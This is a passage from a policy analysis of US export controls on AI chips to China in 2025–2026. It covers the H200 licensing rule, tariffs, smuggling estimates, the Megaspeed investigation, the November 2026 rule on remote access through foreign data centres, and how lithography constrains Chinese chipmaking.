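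A fixed limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the 3.54-fold gap would reach about sevenfold in a year and a half. Companies will press the government to raise the limit as their products outgrow it. Nvidia was already calling the restrictions "outdated" in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*).

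### The other conditions in the January 2026 rule

A chip below both limits gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies that it meets a list of conditions. Otherwise BIS applies its presumption of denial.

Several conditions put American customers first. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exports to China must not delay American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. A strict reading of this second condition would have blocked most H200 sales, since Nvidia was reporting persistent supply shortages in late 2025. But BIS lets exporters allow for normal waiting times, and it seems not to have read the condition strictly, since it later approved nearly 900,000 chip sales.

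The cap limits exports of each chip to half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in total TPP. If Nvidia had shipped 1.5 million H200s to American customers since the chip's launch, it could send up to 750,000 to China. The allowance stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips. The cap also makes it pointless to design another chip just for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales could not be exported. Outsiders cannot easily check compliance, though, because Nvidia does not publish its sales of each model.

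An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment before it leaves, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial stake in the deal. Testing should catch chips that are more powerful than declared, but it doesn't show who will use them later.

BIS relies on checks by the seller and the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and describe the buyer's security and customer screening. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Models trained on the chips may go only to users the exporter has disclosed, unless BIS agrees otherwise. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, whom BIS struggles to inspect.

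The looser policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

#### The 25% tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before it can export them under the rule. The government taxes them when they enter. President Trump imposed the tax on January 14, 2026, in response to a Commerce Department investigation into whether chip imports threaten national security. His proclamation appears in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

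The proclamation imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists American data centres among the exempt uses. Customs normally refunds some duties when a company re-exports goods, but it does not refund this tariff, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*.

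The government probably chose the indirect route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In August 2025 it had announced a more direct arrangement, under which it would take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's proceeds from certain chip sales to China. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect (Fortune, 2025).

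At an assumed price of $25,000, the tariff adds as much as $6,250 to the cost of an H200. This is unlikely to deter many buyers, given that the price of an H200 server in China had already tripled in a year. The tariff raises some money for the US government but does little to limit Chinese computing power.

### What happened when the United States allowed sales

Beijing's response was partly foreseeable from what had happened with the H20. Washington began issuing licences for the chip in July 2025, but Nvidia shipped none to Chinese customers that quarter. Kress thought sales could reach $5 billion the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, according to Fortune. They came to about $50 million. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the expected orders did not come because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

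The H200 followed a similar path on a larger scale. After meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, and after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, Trump said he would allow the sales. BIS issued its rule in January 2026 and had reportedly cleared the ten Chinese buyers by May.

In July, Chinese officials told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training while using Chinese chips to run their models, according to a report carried by AsiaOne. The reported limit of 200,000 was less than a quarter of the number of AI chips Washington had approved for sale.

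Deliveries began in August. Several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, and small numbers arrived through intermediaries. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from data-centre chips in China in the quarter to October 25; its sales forecast for the quarter had assumed none.

Morrison Foerster notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the 600,000 H200s reported there in early November lacked only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

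On November 17, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She had become interim chief executive the week before, when Huang resigned. AsiaOne reported that she gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

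BIS announced its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad only two days before Kress spoke, so political pressure may have contributed. But the stockpile alone could be a sufficient explanation, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while Beijing refused to admit those already there. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule mentions no change to the H200 policy. If the policy is unchanged, Nvidia could still seek licences under the January terms if it wanted to resume.

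### The case for selling

Supporters say chip sales earn money for American research, keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Huang argued in April 2026 that conceding China's market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

#### Revenue

The argument that Nvidia needs revenue from China to fund research was weak in 2026. China accounted for $2.4 billion of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue in the quarter to October 25, or about 2%. Nvidia was also not short of money for research, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion.

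A fully open market would be worth more. Huang estimated in 2025 that China could buy about $50 billion of data-centre chips a year, or about 11% of Nvidia's annual sales at the latest quarter's rate. Sales would reach that level only if Beijing allowed them and Nvidia found the factory capacity without making American customers wait.

#### Dependence on American technology

The argument for selling China chips to keep it dependent starts from the reasonable premise that leaving Nvidia's software is hard, as DeepSeek found when it tried Huawei's chips. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, fewer of them will help improve Huawei's software, and the United States can still cut them off later.

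Chinese companies' orders and the prices they paid leave little doubt that they wanted American chips in 2026. Even servers with Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, were on offer there for more than 20 million yuan each. This demand doesn't prove that Nvidia's software has locked Chinese companies in, because prices of Huawei's chips were rising too, and a company short of computing power will take almost any chip it can get.

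The bigger weakness of selling chips to make China dependent on them is that Beijing can stop that dependence from growing. It kept most of the H200s out even though Chinese companies wanted them, and it steered companies towards Chinese chips for running models. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

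Using dependence as leverage can also weaken it. A threat to cut off supplies works only if the United States is willing to carry it out, and each time it does, buyers have more reason to find other suppliers. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, the large orders never returned. Beijing's own preferences could explain this, but they are easier to defend when the supplier is unreliable.

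#### Huawei's market

Huang has said that US restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to almost nothing, according to BNN Bloomberg. Selling more H200s to China would therefore seem to hurt Huawei.

Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would probably do Huawei little harm for now, because a shortage of memory, not of customers, limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can sell. Each extra H200 therefore adds to China's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. The sales might hold down Huawei's prices and leave it less profit to spend on research, but those prices were still rising in 2026.

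This argument will become stronger if Chinese memory production catches up with demand. Huawei would then need customers more than components, and American chip sales could take those customers away. But Beijing could still protect Huawei by limiting imports, as it did in 2026. It reportedly allowed American chips for training, where Huawei is weakest, and reserved most other work for Chinese chips. Under such terms, China would gain the most useful computing power with little harm to its own chipmakers.

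### The case for refusing

Opponents of sales argue that advanced chips give Chinese laboratories, and possibly the Chinese military, computing power they could not otherwise get. The numbers support the claim about laboratories.

An H200 has the same peak computing power as an H100, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong count as 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026, and about a fifth of ChinaTalk's estimate of the AI computing power available to Chinese developers. Del Sozzo and colleagues reach a similar judgement. They describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but cite an estimate that Huawei's production will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027. On those figures, American sales would mainly increase the quantity of chips available to China rather than their quality.

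Even the chips that Beijing let in are useful. A company that used its 10,000 H200s for a 90-day training run in 16-bit numbers, at 40% of peak speed, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. That is three times the level above which US rules bar certain investments in Chinese AI developers. All 600,000 chips could do sixty times as much in the same period, if a developer could connect and power them.

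Refusing sales brings less benefit than these figures suggest, because a Chinese company that cannot import an H200 may smuggle a better chip or rent one in another country. Refusal also gives Chinese firms more reason to develop substitutes. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap created by export controls will last long. They compare the controls to Britain's failed attempt to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the Industrial Revolution. That comparison is less informative about the next few years, though, when the United States has a large lead in production and may care most about delaying China.

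The military argument is harder to test. Some of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed firms. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and the January rule separately forbids military use, but the US government would struggle to find out which of a large company's projects used the chips. So few H200s have reached the mainland that the episode provides little evidence either way.

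### Who should set the limit

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from BIS. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate included the act in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version in December. The January rule's conditions on American supply serve a similar purpose, but BIS judges whether a company has met them.

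In December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would require the Commerce Department for 30 months to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those then allowed. Putting this performance limit into law would prevent a president from trading it away in a negotiation, but would also make it harder to change if Chinese chips improved faster than expected. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block individual chip sales, much as it can with arms sales.

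The limit should take Beijing's import controls into account. Beijing might relax them and admit the chips waiting in Hong Kong if Huawei suffers a setback or a new model needs more computing power. BIS should therefore approve no more chips than it would accept China using all at once. It could also license the chips in small batches, holding back each batch until the previous one has reached its declared buyer.

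## Stopping smuggling and the renting of chips abroad

A Chinese developer that cannot import enough advanced chips can buy chips smuggled into China, buy through a subsidiary in another country, or rent chips in a data centre abroad. Smuggling breaks US law, and sales to foreign subsidiaries have required a licence since 2023. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, and it probably gave Chinese developers more compute than smuggling did.

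### The size of each leak

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, slightly more than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would provide. ChinaTalk gives a lower figure for smuggling and also estimates how much compute Chinese firms use remotely.

| Leak | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
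| Smuggled into China (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Smuggled into China (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Bought by foreign subsidiaries | No separate estimate | |
| Used remotely in data centres abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

Subsidiaries have no figure of their own because ChinaTalk counts the data centres that Chinese firms build abroad together with the capacity they rent.

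ChinaTalk calls its estimate of remote compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It set a range for each known project, then scaled up the total to allow for projects nobody has found. The largest known project is ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how many it rents.

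Chinese firms seem able to use distant chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk also doubted this because of the delay in sending data to and from China. Chips in a training run constantly exchange data with one another but exchange little with engineers elsewhere. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Fortune (2025) summarised, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia chips there, and planned to take the models home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres.

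### How good the smuggling estimates are

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It listed chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way to lawful buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Separately, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates, so the two support each other less than they otherwise would.

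The weakest number in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling is the share that has become known. Epoch AI assumed 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The cases it lists add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If all of those cases are true, the total would range from about 350,000, if they make up 80% of the trade, to 2.8 million, if they make up 10%.

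Two cases account for almost 90% of the list. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, which allegedly passed at least half of them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the list, so the estimate could change a lot if either case failed.

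Trade statistics provide a partly independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of classifying goods, but a gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by such reasons alone.

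Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. It counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are a poor guide to the size of the trade. The purchasing records do show that some buyers feel safe enough to list restricted chips publicly.

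Smuggled chips matter more for training models than for running them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that they made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024 and 6% of its compute for running models. The ranges are wide, at 1% to 40% for training and 1% to 30% for running models, so smuggling could have been a minor problem or a serious one that year.

### The Megaspeed investigation

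Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

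Officials also want to know who owns Megaspeed. C4ADS describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to look into the company's "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies" (Cotton). Singapore's police said they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law (Cherney, Reuters). The Reuters report also mentions *New York Times* findings that customers in China appeared to be remotely using chips Megaspeed had sent to Malaysia and Indonesia.

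The suspicions about Megaspeed therefore involve all three leaks, which the law treats differently. If the missing chips went to China without a licence, someone broke export law. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were a Chinese company, its suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that stayed in Malaysia. But a company without a Chinese parent could generally rent chips to Chinese customers legally at the time.

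In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Commerce, the lead department on the matter, had not supported blacklisting Megaspeed, although four other agencies wanted to. President Trump called the two positions different but acceptable, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Megaspeed said on November 15 that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

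Blacklisting Megaspeed would let BIS stop new supplies without waiting for a conviction. But it would seriously harm a company that may be innocent, and its customers could move to another cloud provider. The listing would also not automatically cover companies that Megaspeed owns while BIS's rule on majority-owned firms remains suspended. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that a general rule on foreign data centres would affect China far more than listing one company. She sees policy moving towards tighter controls after Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia.

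### What each remedy for smuggling can detect

Export controls assume that a government can check what happens to a chip after its sale. They do not themselves provide a way to do it, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out. The main proposals would each expose different kinds of smuggling:

| Remedy | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More BIS staff | Odd patterns in trade records and company ownership | Shipments with convincing paperwork |
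| Customer checks | Buyers with unclear owners, or with orders too big for their data centres | Well-prepared front companies, and sellers who are in on the scheme |
| Inspections | Chips missing on the day of the visit | Chips removed later, and where missing chips went |
| Whistleblower rewards | Schemes that look lawful on paper but that insiders know about | Small groups in which everybody profits |
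| Chips that report their location | Chips that answer from the wrong place or stop answering | Who is using a chip remotely |

#### Customer checks and inspections

Customer checks are the cheapest of these measures, and a simple one might have exposed the biggest known case early. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the front company had nowhere to store or use the servers it was buying. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed Megaspeed was importing more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold. A seller can compare an order with the buyer's floor space and power supply before shipping. This check will not help if the seller's own employees are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege Supermicro's were.

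Companies have also tried checking after the sale. Nvidia reportedly asked Supermicro and Dell to confirm that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, 2025). But smugglers have removed processors from servers after an inspection, so inspectors need to come back without warning.

Inspectors don't have to count every chip. If 37% of an operator's chips are missing, the share unaccounted for at Megaspeed, inspectors who check ten serial numbers at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance. Random inspections therefore work best against large-scale diversion, which also adds the most to Chinese compute.

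#### Staff and rewards

More investigators would make smuggling riskier, and the risk seems too low now. Fortune (2026) reports that in the year to May 2026 BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology smuggled to China. Of that, $252 million came from one case about chipmaking tools, in which the penalty was twice the value of the goods. If BIS caught a quarter of the trade and fined every smuggler it caught at that rate, fines would average half the value of all the goods shipped. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler's markup would at least cover the average fine. Prison sentences and seizures add to the risk, but a higher chance of being caught would probably deter more smugglers than larger fines on the few who are caught.

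BIS may need some of its extra staff to process licence applications rather than investigate, because its newest rules will bring in many more applications. Investigators also need the host government's cooperation to inspect a foreign data centre.

Rewards for whistleblowers would bring in information that outside checks cannot. Singapore opened a fraud case over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips after an anonymous tip, and its home affairs minister said no foreign government had asked for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. On those terms, an informant whose tip led to the $252 million penalty would have received $25 million to $76 million, enough to persuade even a well-paid sales manager to come forward. But large rewards also attract weak and malicious tips, which investigators have to sort through.

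#### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require that, before export, advanced chips have a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted.

One way to check where a chip is located is to time how long it takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than about 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this method to confirm that a chip was still in Johor. If the chip had moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner cannot speed up the reply,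 so a distant chip cannot pass as a near one unless somebody copies its key.

If a chip doesn't respond to a location check, it may be in China, or it may be broken or disconnected. Older chips would need a software update to support the checks, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. The checks also can't detect when a customer in Beijing is using a chip in Johor, because they only show where the chip is. The method works best as a guide for inspectors, who could visit sites where many chips have stopped responding.

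Some engineers want chips to also record how much work they do, which could expose an undeclared training run. That technology is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years before enough chips had it.

Location reporting could also put off lawful buyers. Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that worries about Nvidia's ability to track its hardware have already caused friction with Beijing. This matters more to a policymaker who wants to keep China dependent on American chips than to one whose main aim is to stop diversion.

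### Sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries

Before October 2023, a Chinese company could have a subsidiary in Singapore buy chips that the parent could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) then based its licence requirement on where the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters.

*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains how the requirement later became uncertain, almost by accident. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved it to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether it would still enforce this requirement. BIS answered publicly a year later, in guidance of May 31, 2026, which confirmed that suppliers had needed licences for these sales all along.

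The guidance was more lenient about chips already in place. It allowed "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise followed the rules to keep using and servicing them until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide".

A supplier can apply the 2023 rule only if it knows who the buyer's ultimate parent is, and the Megaspeed case shows how hard that can be to establish. Chinese firms also had an easy alternative, since a local company with no Chinese parent could buy and install the chips and rent them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary, so the rule probably changed who owned the chips more than who used them.

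### Why renting was legal

US export law covers goods, software and technology that move from one country or person to another. When a customer rents computing power over a network, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only results. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power this way was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

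That position was reasonable before companies could build a leading AI model by renting a few thousand chips. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At ChinaTalk's rate of about 2.5 H100s per B200, that contract covers the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s. Tencent could not have obtained a US licence to import those chips, because the B200 is too powerful to qualify even under the looser policy of January 2026. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted technology through cloud services in other countries.

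To close the gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would put remote use of controlled chips under the same law as physical exports. BIS instead used its existing powers to regulate the chips that a data centre receives.

### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

Under the new rule, anybody who exports an advanced chip, or transfers it abroad, needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips that serve those companies. Dividing by each chip's TPP gives the limits for H200s and B300s:

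12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 56,000 ≈ 214 B300s

A developer could still do useful work below the threshold. Running 758 H200s for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, just under the 10<sup>25</sup> limit in the US investment rules. Tencent's contract in Japan is about fifty times the threshold.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work and copy data as one system. The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after its chips arrive, and even if it bought the chips from somebody else.

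Companies can still use rented chips for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media run on. The Commerce Department considers these less of a security threat, but the exemption will be difficult to police. ByteDance and Alibaba run huge recommendation systems and train language models, and they can do both on the same chips. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. It would be harder to tell one kind of AI work from another when the customer has a reason to mislabel it.

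#### Data centres that already serve Chinese customers

Operators that were already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat matters more to operators that plan to expand, because they will want Nvidia's next chips, than to those content to run their present chips until they wear out.

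BIS also makes claims about whether some earlier deployments for Chinese customers were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. These claims could expose operators to liability for contracts they signed when BIS's published opinions treated renting as not covered by the law. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. The threshold and the method of adding up linked sites are likely to draw the most objections.

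#### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This part of the rule targets smuggling by letting BIS ask about the buyer before the chips leave. Previously, BIS might have learned of a front company only after the chips had gone.

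Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption does not seem to cover the rules on serving Chinese customers, so an American operator in Malaysia would still need a licence to provide large amounts of compute to ByteDance.

Smugglers can move to countries that are not on the list. C4ADS traced some shipments through India, which is not one of the five. BIS will have to watch trade data for sudden jumps in other countries, and will probably be a few months behind.

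### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to control chips worldwide. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), made a country's access to chips depend on its relationship with the United States.

It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China remained cut off. Each country in between, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A country could raise its cap to as much as double by aligning its controls with American ones, but it could not join the top tier.

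The caps had a large exception for trusted companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that operators from the United States and certain allies could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, while other operators could get approval only for particular places. Much of the construction would probably have gone ahead under American ownership.

The caps would have restrained renting by limiting how many chips each country had to rent out. ByteDance's largest rented cluster in Southeast Asia might eventually reach 250,000 B300-equivalents, more than ten times one country's cap. But the caps would also have limited buyers with no Chinese customers, such as a Swiss university or a Saudi oil company. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule.

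Nothing replaced the Diffusion Rule for eighteen months. Officials circulated a draft in February 2026 but withdrew it within weeks, which a former official attributed to divisions within the administration. Reuters reports that in the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. The November rule is better targeted than the Diffusion Rule because, outside the five countries, it mostly concerns who uses the chips. But it came after Chinese firms had signed many of their long contracts.

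### What the rule is likely to achieve, and who pays for it

Cutting off all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers use remotely would reduce their total by more than a third, from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 1.8 million, which is a larger reduction than any change to the H200 licences could achieve.

The real effect will be smaller, because BIS may license some existing services and recommendation systems are exempt. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to apply to data centres inside the United States, where Chinese customers could still rent chips. Christian Chung, who prefers leasing chips to selling them, would welcome that, but anyone who wants to limit Chinese compute would see it as the next loophole.

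Splitting orders into small lots would help Chinese firms little. To replace 1.03 million H100-equivalents in lots just under the threshold, they would need about 1,350 unconnected data centres. They could run finished models that way, though awkwardly, but a large training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network. The rule should therefore hurt training most. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS giving that as the rule's purpose.

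Chinese firms will regain some of the lost compute in other ways. Smuggled chips will be worth more to firms that can no longer rent, and Beijing will have a stronger reason to let in the H200s in Hong Kong. Those chips could replace more than half of ChinaTalk's total for remotely accessed compute. BIS cannot prevent the smuggling or the H200 imports by regulating foreign data centres.

Cloud companies bear the most immediate cost. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and an operator that fails to get a licence may have to break them. The operator should be able to find other tenants while Nvidia's chips remain scarce, though perhaps at a lower price. Operators must also find out who ultimately owns each customer and track how much compute that customer uses. Ansari notes that cloud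 companies already record chip use for billing, so measuring it should be easier than establishing ownership, although no provider can see what a customer rents from its competitors.

The five host countries have more reason to resent the rule. A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a US licence to buy chips that a nearby American rival can buy without one. American cloud companies were already investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the exemption will help them take business from local firms. The exemption has a security rationale, because the US government can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, but governments in the region may see it as protectionism.

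These governments also have to help enforce the controls. In 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules (Fortune (2025)). The Commerce Department now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties include import restrictions and further licence requirements. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the rule the day after its release.

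Washington needs these countries' customs records, help from their police and permission to inspect. It would be more likely to get them if a country could be removed from the list by cooperating, for example by letting inspectors check serial numbers at random and by explaining gaps like the one in Malaysia's trade figures.

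## Restricting chipmaking machines and memory

A chipmaking machine can add compute every year for a decade or longer, whereas an AI chip adds a fixed amount that loses value as newer chips appear. Refusing to sell China a machine can therefore deprive its developers of far more compute than refusing to sell it a chip, but the effect comes later. A factory needs months to install and tune a new machine and months more to turn its first wafers into finished chips, and in the meantime Chinese firms still have the machines they bought earlier.

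A machine ban that begins in 2027 would help little if AI changes the balance of power by 2028. For keeping a lead into the 2030s, though, restricting machines matters more than restricting H200s. An HBM ban would take effect sooner than a machine ban but later than an H200 ban. HBM is a component, so the ban would limit Huawei's production as soon as its stocks ran out.

### How older machines make newer chips

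A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals, and the factory then etches the pattern into the surface. It repeats this dozens of times to build up the chip in layers. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

finest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k depends on the factory's process, and 0.3 is close to the practical limit.

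The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, usually with an aperture of 0.33.

DUV immersion: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

These results don't match labels such as "7 nanometres", which no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. EUV light is also much harder to handle. Air and glass absorb it, so ASML's machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

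A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. It prints every other line, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the lines in between. Two exposures can reduce the smallest feature size from 43 nanometres to about 21, and four can reduce it to about 11. TSMC used this method with DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips.

The method costs more because every extra exposure requires machine time, etching and another alignment accurate to a few nanometres. It also wastes more chips. If a process needs 30 extra exposures and each ruins 1% of the chips, about 74% survive (0.99<sup>30</sup>). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese factories accept these costs to produce Huawei's Ascend chips.

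Chinese chipmakers don't need many immersion machines to make AI chips. Suppose one machine exposes 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion passes. That machine could then process 35,000 wafers a year, and about seven machines could handle the 20,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis allowed for Ascend dies.

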